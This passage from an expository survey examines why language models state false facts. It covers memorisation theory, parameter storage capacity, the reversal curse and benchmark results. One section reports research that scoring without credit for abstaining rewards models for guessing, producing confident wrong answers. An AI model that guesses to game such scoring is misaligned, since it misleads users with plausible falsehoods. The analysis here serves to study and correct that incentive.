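The left side is the information that the finished model $M$ contains about the training set $X$, beyond what could be inferred from the true distribution $P$. It therefore measures only what is peculiar to the sample, such as noise. The right side means that this information is at least a constant fraction of the whole dataset. They also trained simple classifiers on the cluster task, and an attacker who could only query the classifiers recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average.

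The proofs assume that the subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language. In real text, sentences about Lyon help a model predict sentences about Marseille. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) studies clusters shaped like Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions. It shows that the excess information a learner must store about its examples falls as $d/n$, where $n$ is here the number of examples from the cluster (the result ignores logarithmic factors and holds up to about $n=\sqrt{d}$). With 10,000 dimensions, the learner must store roughly 10,000 excess bits for a single example but 100 bits for 100 examples. By analogy, a model has to store incidental details of wording along with a rare fact, but can forget them once it has read the fact in many wordings.

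Feldman and colleagues connect their clusters to language models by noting that contexts with similar meanings have nearby embeddings and usually the same label. This description fits questions about capital cities poorly, because similar questions have different answers. The theorems show that a good learner may have to memorize single examples, but not that a network can do so without becoming less accurate on similar ones.

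### One network, a rule and some facts

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, ask whether one network can do both. Their model is simple enough to solve. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its label is

$$y = \begin{cases} \text{sign}(w_\star \cdot x/\sqrt{d}) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \\ \pm 1 \text{ at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

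The first line is the rule, which a hidden vector $w_\star$ determines. The second line gives the facts, which are random labels that no rule can predict. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples, with nothing to mark which follow the rule and which are facts. Its generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which its prediction doesn't match the rule, and its memorisation error is the share of training facts that it gets wrong. Most earlier theory would have treated the random labels as noise that the learner could ignore.

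Farné and colleagues let $n$ and $d$ grow together with the ratio $\alpha = n/d$ fixed. In that limit, both errors converge to exact values given by a few equations. They solve these equations for several learners that minimize the training error plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on large weights, where $\lambda$ is the regularisation strength.

A linear classifier can't both learn the rule and recall the facts at any $\lambda$. Even if it found $w_\star$ exactly, it would get half the facts wrong, because their labels don't depend on the rule.

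Kernel methods can. They predict a label from an input's similarity to each training example, and they behave like very wide networks whose first layer stays fixed. For the kernels in the analysis, only two numbers turn out to matter, so one can write the similarity as

$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is essentially the cosine similarity of the two inputs. With 10,000 dimensions, two unrelated inputs have a $\rho$ of around 0.01 and a $\rho^2$ of around 0.0001, while an input compared with itself scores 1 on both. The first term lets thousands of weak similarities add up to an estimate of the rule. The second is negligible unless the model meets the very same example again, so the model can use it to correct one label and leave the others alone. A single learner thus has an overlapping code and a separated code for the same input, which complementary learning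 systems theory had assigned to different parts of the brain. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes a similar effect under the name benign overfitting, where memorized examples distort a model's predictions only in their immediate neighbourhood.

Excess capacity makes room for the second term. A network of limited width can achieve perfect recall only if it has enough adjustable weights relative to $d$, and with further width it can do better on both tasks at once.

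Regularisation determines how much of that room goes to facts. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, any kernel with $\mu_\star > 0$ recalls every fact, whatever the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$. But this may not be the best setting for the rule. With squared error as the training loss, the best setting for the rule depends on the share of facts through the number

$$s = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

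The best $\lambda$ is $s\,\mu_1^2 - \mu_\star^2$, or practically zero if that is negative. When 10% of the labels are facts, $s$ is 0.94. If $\mu_\star^2$ is smaller than $0.94\,\mu_1^2$, the learner needs some regularisation to learn the rule as well as it can, and it loses some facts. If $\mu_\star^2$ is larger, it recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. At equality, it has perfect recall and the lowest generalisation error that any of these kernels achieves with this loss. At $\alpha = 2.2$ that error is 20.8%, against 20.1% for the best possible method. With 50% facts, $s$ rises to 5.3, so the memory term $\mu_\star^2$ has to be much larger. For the hinge loss, the other loss studied, the two optima are close but don't coincide.

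As the data grow, the generalisation error of these learners falls only as $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, while the best possible method achieves $1/\alpha$. With a hundred times more data, the learners' error falls by a factor of 10 instead of 100. For squared error, no choice of kernel or regularisation avoids this slower rate, so increasing $\lambda$ and giving up recall wouldn't help. Farné and colleagues know of a method that would reach the faster rate, but it couldn't store the facts, and they leave open whether any network can do both.

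They also tried networks that learn their own internal codes. The training set had 6,144 photographs, in which the cats and dogs had correct labels and 1,228 cars had random ones. After training each network, they froze it and refitted only its last layer at different values of $\lambda$. A two-layer network still showed some trade-off between classifying new cats and dogs and recalling the cars' labels. In a four-layer network, the last layer that did best on new cats and dogs also gave every car its random label.

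The experiment gives more direct evidence about similar facts than the exact solution does, because the inputs in the solved model are nearly orthogonal and no fact closely resembles another. In the experiment, the network learned different labels for cars even though cars resemble one another. But cars look quite unlike cats and dogs, so memorizing their labels was unlikely to disturb the rule.

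### How many bits a parameter holds

If prediction rewards storing facts, a model's capacity limits how many it can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of up to half a billion parameters (weights) on invented biographies of up to 10 million people. Each biography gave randomly chosen attributes, such as a birth date, university and employer, which contained 47.6 bits of information per person in addition to the name. They used the loss on the names and attributes, excluding the filler words, to calculate the minimum amount of information each model must have stored. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models reached about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

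In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences of random tokens instead of text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits. They measured memorization as the information in the dataset minus the length of the shortest code for the dataset given the trained model. As they enlarged the dataset, this amount rose and then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

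Several differences probably contribute to the gap. In the random sequences, every token counts as stored information and always follows the same preceding tokens. The biographies are worded in many ways, and the capacity the model uses to learn sentence patterns doesn't count as stored information. Allen-Zhu and Li also spelled most names with several tokens.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (October 2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, removed both complications. Their facts were random triples of subject, relation and answer, each a single token, and they looked for the smallest model that got every fact right. For datasets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. Their models had no prose to learn, so the capacity used to learn language can't fully explain why the 2024 figure was lower than 3.6. But their criterion was stricter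 than that of Morris and colleagues, who gave credit for partial knowledge.

Basareh and colleagues found that the number of facts a one-layer model can memorize grows exponentially with its width, the length of its internal vectors. A width of about 19 was enough for 49,920 facts, and the layer had only 4,617 parameters. But the model also needed an embedding for each of its 16,640 entities, and these embeddings made up 99% of its parameters. The result is still striking because the model recalled every fact even though at most 19 vectors can be mutually orthogonal in 19 dimensions. Capacity theorems for associative memories also allow far more items than dimensions. However, the facts were random and lacked the natural similarity between entities such as France and Spain.

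*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a rough figure of 2 to 4 bits to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models from how many facts they can recall.

### Possible storage and learned storage

These measurements don't show that ordinary pretraining fills the available space with facts. Basareh and colleagues showed each fact up to 40,000 times and tuned the training settings exhaustively. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the width a model needed grew much faster with the number of facts, even with the same architecture. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity dropped to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000, and many facts appear fewer than 100 times in any training corpus.

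Space is also much scarcer in practice than in these experiments. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a model has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store only about 0.002 bits per training token. When they trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity and only then began to do better on new text, perhaps because the lack of space forced them to share information between passages. Their measure of memorization leaves out whatever a reference model trained on more text can also predict, so a widely known fact such as the capital of France counts mostly as generalisation. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for a conflict between predicting well and storing facts.

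When a model has limited space, storing common facts lowers the loss more than storing rare ones. Picking one answer out of 16,000 takes 14 bits, or about seven parameters at 2 bits each. Storing that answer saves up to 14 bits of loss each time the fact appears, so the same seven parameters reduce the total loss a thousand times as much for a fact that appears 1,000 times as for one that appears once. The formula for merging two facts gives a similar result. If one fact appears 999 times and the other once, merging them adds about 7.9 nats to the total loss over training, which is negligible next to the loss on trillions of other tokens.

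Feldman's argument partly answers this, since a great many rare facts can together make up a substantial share of new text even if each is worth little. But the theorem describes what the best possible learner would do, and pretraining includes no test of whether the model can still recall a fact that appeared once. One would therefore expect errors on such facts even if storing them were worthwhile.

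Another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li suggests that models can store far less knowledge than they have room for. They mixed the biographies with junk text, so that only one token in eight was useful, and still showed each fact 100 times. The models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without the junk. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage, much like a website's name at the top of its pages, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

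## The view that errors come from rare facts and rewarded guessing

A model can't recall a fact that its training text never contained, even with unlimited storage. A model can't infer a person's birthday from their name and career, so if it has never read the date, it can only guess, however well it keeps similar facts apart. According to the third view, much of what looks like confused recall is this kind of guessing.

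Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala formalized the idea mathematically in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it to questions and answers and explained why later training leaves many of the errors in place. They published a revised version with new experiments in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood.

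### Calibration

Weather forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much, for example by forecasting the yearly average chance of rain every day. Similarly, a model is calibrated if it gives each date a 1/365 probability of being a stranger's birthday.

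For a language model, the comparison is with the source of its training text. Kalai and colleagues need only a weak version of calibration. They take the set $T$ of all responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and define miscalibration as

$$\delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$$

where $\hat{p}(T)$ is the probability that the model produces a response in $T$, and $p(T)$ is the probability that the source does. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model gave these responses too little probability overall, scaling them all up by the same factor would lower the cross-entropy loss, so the model would not yet be at a minimum. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining. It was less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

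### From judging answers to giving them

The central step in the argument turns the question of how often a model produces falsehoods into a question about classification. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training source and the other half are random picks from a set $E$ of plausible falsehoods. The task is to tell which are valid. Any language model can take this test, by accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejecting it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

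$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is its error rate on the test, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements.

The proof treats the two kinds of mistake on the test separately. If the model accepts a falsehood, it generates that falsehood with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, which is over twice the falsehood's $1/(2|E|)$ share of the test.

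Now suppose the model rejects some valid statements. The source produces these with some total probability, and calibration requires the model to assign about the same total to statements below the threshold. The model gives each rejected valid statement a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they account for little of that total, and the rest must go to falsehoods.

So a calibrated model generates falsehoods at least to the extent that it can't recognise them. It can learn to recognise misspellings because spelling follows patterns shared across words, but no such pattern helps it recognise a wrong birthday for someone who isn't in its training data.

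### Facts seen exactly once

Turning this into a number requires knowing how many facts the training text lacks. Alan Turing's method for estimating this uses the share of samples that occur exactly once, which is approximately the probability that the next sample will be new.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays. Twenty million people have their birthday mentioned once, and another eight million have theirs mentioned ten times each. The once-seen share of statements, $s$, is 20 million out of 100 million, or 20%, although the people mentioned once make up 71% of all the people mentioned. The next birthday question from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday the model has never seen.

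For such a person, a calibrated model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so on the validity test the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half of the statements about these people. These errors make up 10% of the whole test, and doubling that gives 20%. Generating answers directly gives an error rate of $0.2 \times 364/365$, or 19.9%, because a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

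The theorem subtracts some corrections for chance. With $N$ training examples and $|E|$ wrong answers to each question,

$$\text{err} \geq s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

with a probability of at least 99%. In the example, a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18.0% of birthday questions wrong. With a million statements instead of 100 million and the same 20% share, the guarantee drops to 7.7%, so the theorem is informative only for large collections of facts.

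The bound uses once-seen facts to estimate how many people the model has never read about. It does not imply that models get the once-seen facts wrong. The supplementary proof for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) constructs a calibrated learner that remembers every answer it has seen, even once, and whose error rate is almost as low as the bound allows. All its errors concern people it has never read about.

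Feldman's long-tail argument gives a reason to memorize facts seen only once, but real models often fail to do so. The resulting errors are in addition to those the theorem guarantees, so they need a different explanation. One possible explanation is that models need to see a fact many times to store it, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did.

### What the bound assumes

The theorem holds for any learning method, but only in an idealised setting. In this setting, each question has one correct answer apart from "I don't know", and that answer can be written in only one way. The correct answers are random and independent of each other, so there is no pattern to learn. The training text contains no errors, and its examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the test questions.

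Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text and varied wordings to raise the error rate, so the lower bound would still hold. Other departures from its assumptions could raise or lower the rate. A surname hints at where a person was born, so a model can do better than chance on many facts it has never read. Users may also ask mostly about famous people, which would lower the error rate, while test designers look for hard questions, which raises it.

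Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. If the source declines to give a date 30% of the time, a calibrated model that hasn't learned the date will also decline 30% of the time and will invent a date the other 70%. Training has matched the model to how often writers decline, but to avoid inventing dates it would have to decline every time it hasn't learned the date.

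In the 2023 version of the theory, the model produced statements without being asked questions, and all statements missing from the training text were equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use this framework to ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement outside its training data. Hallucination requires innovation, since all the training data are true, and they prove that innovation also leads to hallucination with high probability. Giving up calibration is therefore not enough if the model still produces new statements. More training data alone would not eliminate the errors either.

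This result is less general than it sounds, because the assumption about missing statements rules out generalisation. A calculator, for example, correctly computes sums that no one has ever written down. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, however.

### A model doesn't have to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that finished systems can avoid hallucination, although the title of the 2023 paper suggests otherwise. Their example is a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text because people write "I don't know" far less often.

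A deployed assistant doesn't need to imitate the frequencies of its training text, so the objection is a good one. Users want a different kind of calibration, in which a system that is 90% confident is right about 90% of the time. A system calibrated this way can still decline to answer whenever its confidence is low. Pretraining provides some of what it needs, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates differs measurably from one that puts nearly all of it on a single date.

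Declining to answer may be an excellent way to prevent hallucination, but it doesn't improve exact recall, because the missing fact is still missing. Evaluations therefore need to count wrong answers and declined ones separately.

### Why later training may leave the errors in place

After pretraining, developers train a model further to be helpful and truthful, and they could teach it to decline when it doesn't know. On this view, they may not do so thoroughly because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" less credit than a fair answer containing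 errors.

They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions first in the standard way, then with an instruction that wrong answers carry no penalty.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Standard | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Standard | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
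| GPT-5-mini | No penalty | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | No penalty | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the standard version, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt invites guessing, GPT-5-mini has slightly higher accuracy. It attempts about 62 more questions per hundred but gets only about six more right, so its earlier refusals were mostly well judged.

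Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, then answering with a probability $q$ of being right earns on average

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $q > t$. With a penalty of 3 points, for instance, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which a model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. Accuracy also fell for the other three models they tried (GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the technique. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the technique improved every model's score at every penalty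 they tried. With no penalty, they used a variant that picked the better of the two answers.

This establishes that the usual scoring favours guessing, but not that it is the main reason models guess. Showing that would require training the same model under different scoring rules. Another of their results suggests incentives are only part of the problem. When models lost 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer and the prompt stated the rule, all four scored below zero without the technique. They would have done better by declining every question, so they were badly overestimating their chances of being right.

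### How the newest models score

AA-Omniscience, a major test from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions, and a model's score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. xAI's Grok 4 gave the most correct answers, but Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the lead of Anthropic's models to their low rate of hallucination.

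Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on this version, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the most correct answers, 68%, and a net score of 46.

The company publishes each model's accuracy, net score and "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Readers can use these to estimate how often each model was right, wrong, or neither. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from earlier results by Artificial Analysis, except Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy, which comes from another of its summaries. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from a news article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

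| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Results from Google's three models show that missing knowledge and guessing are separate problems. Wrong answers fell from 40% to 5%, while correct answers rose only from 54% to 59%. The change of questions makes the gain in knowledge look smaller than it was, but most of the improvement came from declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 and Fable 5.1 a score of 43.

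Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the company's main ranking of models, so at least one prominent leaderboard has stopped rewarding every guess. Some models also now decline to answer much more often. The timing fits the theory that incentives encourage guessing, though developers had other reasons to reduce hallucination.

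The other widely used test, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, which models answer without any tools. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% right, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on this test is hard to compare across companies because models differ so much in how often they decline to answer. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, when models were given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models to give their best guess, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The resulting accuracy is a better measure of what models can recall, but it no longer shows whether they decline when they don't know the answer.

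### Frequency or similarity

Errors should depend on how often a fact appeared in training if rarity causes them, and on how many similar facts there are if clustering does. Both views predict errors on an obscure academic's birthday, which is rare in training data and resembles millions of other birthdays.

National capitals are a better test. There are nearly 200 of them, in sentences of almost identical form, but each appears very often. Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get them wrong, as expected if errors depend on frequency. A defender of the clustering view could reply that repetition gives each capital a wide enough margin to survive interference from the others. A fact that appears once and resembles no other should be hard to recall if rarity causes errors, but easy if clustering does.

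Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles. The rare-fact view has trouble explaining this, because publications tend to appear many times, on their writers' web pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the once-seen bound doesn't explain such errors, and suggest that the models may represent these facts poorly.

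Their simplest example of a poor model resembles the clustering view. An old-fashioned program that predicts each word from the previous two can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". It has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" the same way for both, so it is wrong at least half the time. In associative memory terms, the two questions have the same key but different answers. The statistical account therefore allows for interference as a cause of error, but doesn't estimate how much of it occurs in large language models.

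Some models' wrong answers vary when a question is repeated, which looks more like guessing than settled confusion. Asked three times for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. If it had confused Kalai with one particular person, it would more likely have given the same date each time. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors on SimpleQA also seem to have varied between attempts, since declining after inconsistent answers removed about two thirds of them. However, a near-tie between two similar facts could also make a model's answers vary.

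Ignorance is a less likely explanation for errors on FACTS Parametric, a closed-book test described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). The test includes only questions that models found difficult, but Wikipedia had to support every answer, so the models had probably read the facts. The once-seen bound can't explain errors on facts that were in the training text. The models either failed to store those facts or stored them but couldn't retrieve them, and the tests in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* are meant to distinguish these two failures.

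## The view that facts are stored but hard to reach

A language model can finish a sentence from Wikipedia correctly and then fail to answer a plain question about the same fact. According to the fourth view, many factual errors occur because the weights contain the answer but the question doesn't elicit it. Prediction training teaches a model to produce an answer after particular words, and the model may not produce it after different ones.

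Zahn and colleagues object that training gives different facts keys that are too similar. The view in this section is that different ways of asking for a single fact have keys that are too different, so recall fails because the model generalises too little. A model could have both problems.

### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", each in 30 wordings. When the name came first in training, the largest version gave the right description for 50% of the names but never the right name for a description. Given a description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. When the description came first in training, it gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions but the right description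 for only 0.1% of the names. Models can answer in both directions when the statement is in the prompt.

GPT-4 had a milder form of the problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. When given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time.

The usual explanation, which *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) sets out, is that training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B from A and never directly for predicting A from B. In probability theory the two directions belong together:

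$$p(A,B) = p(A)\,p(B\mid A) = p(B)\,p(A\mid B)$$

A model that had learned the joint probability on the left could answer both questions. But if A always comes first in the text, training only tests the model on $p(A)$ and $p(B\mid A)$. Kitouni and colleagues called this the factorization curse in 2024 and, like several others whom *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* cites, blamed the left-to-right objective. On this account, the loss neither rewards nor penalises knowing the reverse fact.

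Changing the training objective helps. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), the model GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where the left-to-right model Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and reversal improved greatly. They argue that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text don't remove the curse, because many facts are rare and may never appear in the opposite order.

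More recent work suggests that the left-to-right objective doesn't completely prevent models from recalling facts in reverse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, yet a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversals rose from near zero to 50%.

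Their proof covers a one-layer transformer, whose central matrix records how strongly each person, as input, points to each person as output. "Alice's husband is Bob" fills the entry from Alice to Bob. The reverse question needs the entry from Bob to Alice, but without the extra sentences this entry is no larger than those from Bob to other people's wives, so the margin over them is exactly zero. The identity sentences fill the entries from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, then favours a matrix with a small nuclear norm, which is low when a few patterns account for the whole matrix. A simplified case with one couple shows what follows:

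$$\left\|\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\right\|_* \approx 2.24 \qquad \left\|\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\right\|_* = 2$$

Filling in the missing entry makes the matrix simpler, so the model learns a fact that was not in its training data. The preference for simple solutions produces a correct fact here, though one might expect it to blur facts together. However, the proof assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", so much of the connection between the two relations is built in from the start.

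### Keys that contain too much

A fact can also depend on its original form in ways other than direction. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had one biography, and every biography gave six details in the same order. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had memorized the biographies but answered almost none of the new questions, regardless of model size or training time.

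Accuracy improved a great deal when the training text included several differently worded biographies of each person, or when the sentences came in a different order each time. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the details from the models' internal states. After training on varied text, the classifiers could read a person's employer almost directly from the state at the person's name. After training on one fixed biography per person, the information was spread over the other words as well.

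The model had stored the employer under a key made up of the name, birth date, birthplace, university and subject studied. This works for predicting the next word of the biography, since the text contains all of those details, but a question that mentions only the name doesn't match the key. Shuffling the biography's sentences makes the other details unreliable, leaving only the name as a reliable cue.

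Real training text is more favorable to recall than this. Rewording the biographies of some people also helped with questions about people whose biographies never varied. Mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for later, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with a single biography each. BERT-style models, which see the text on both sides of a gap, could still answer the questions only when the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as a day, month and year.

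In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) hid 100 pairs of tokens in random sequences that followed ten templates. When each pair appeared in more templates, a small transformer took longer to learn the pairs but recalled them better in templates where it had never seen them. With little training time, a moderate number of templates per pair worked best. When each pair appeared in very few templates, the transformer in some setups never learned to recall the pairs in new templates, however long training continued.

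Even for the least varied data, there is a solution that works across templates. Replacing both the input embeddings and the output layer with those of a model trained on varied data helped the remaining layers learn it. If a fact occurs in only one template, a key that includes the template predicts the training text as well as a key that leaves it out, so the loss does not favor the key without the template, even though that key is more useful.

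Repetition itself doesn't seem to make facts hard to reach. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) first made pretrained models memorize invented pairs joined by a meaningless token, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Before fine-tuning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 36% of ordinary prompts correctly after 20 passes over 100 pairs for each of five relations. One pass of fine-tuning, with 50 pairs and a single wording, raised accuracy to 76% on pairs that had appeared in training only with the meaningless token.

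For pairs of books and authors, one example and one wording were enough to reach 100% accuracy in that wording and about 75% in others with eight passes. More memorization also led to better generalisation. Fine-tuning on 50 of the pairs produced 35% accuracy in new wordings after three earlier passes over the pairs, and 98% after ten.

This result fits with Allen-Zhu and Li's seemingly opposite finding if the content of the key is what matters. "Gene Finley [X]" contains only the person and a stand-in for the relation, so once the model learns what [X] means, every pair becomes available. Wu and colleagues also used models that had already been through ordinary pretraining, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li trained theirs from scratch.

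### Knowing something without being able to use it

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) treats the reversal curse as one case of a wider failure. The title comes from experiments in which rats noticed where the food was in a maze when they weren't hungry, then ran straight to it later when they were. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly lack this ability. In their view, models learn what helps with the present prediction but can't reach the same information for other uses.

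Their clearest example uses thousands of code books, each of which turns 40 input symbols into output symbols. The model read the complete definition of every book and many messages encoded with it, but for some books, certain symbols never appeared in the messages. The model could recite the definitions, including the entries for those symbols, and could encode the symbols when the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, it scored close to zero on messages made up of those symbols.

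They also trained a model on 20,000 facts and the reversals of 19,800 of them. This was ample evidence that the relations could be reversed, yet the model got almost none of the remaining 200 reversals right. When Lampinen and colleagues put the relevant training document back into the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, performance was very good. This depended on some training documents containing facts together with their reversals. Without such documents, the model reached only about 12% even with the right document in the prompt.

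*Latent learning*, which McClelland co-wrote, adds to complementary learning systems theory the idea that the brain's fast memory can recall a whole experience for a use the brain had not anticipated, as well as protect old knowledge.

In another set of tests, ordinary models did fairly well on reversals when related entities shared properties, so that a model could infer that eagles have wings from what it knew about birds. They did worse when the researchers reduced these associations. These associations can therefore make up for a fact being hard to reach, but only if the fact is typical of related entities, so they don't help with a birth date.

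### How WikiProfile separates missing facts from unreachable ones

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (February 2026) applies the distinction to large commercial models. Its test, WikiProfile, asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, so the researchers define storage by what a model can do.

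They call a fact encoded if the model can produce it in a setting very close to the training text. The model receives about the first 100 words of the Wikipedia passage, ending just before the answer. It passes if it can correctly either continue the passage or answer a question about the missing words.

To count as knowing the fact, the model must also answer four questions without the passage. Two ask, in different wordings, for the entity that comes later in the passage, and the other two are reversed. For example, one question asks for the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again, and its reversal asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with them. The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are right.

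The researchers ran the four questions with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate text before it answers. They always ran the encoding tests without it, so that a model couldn't pass by working out the answer. The table shows results for some of the 13 models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but never known |
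|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
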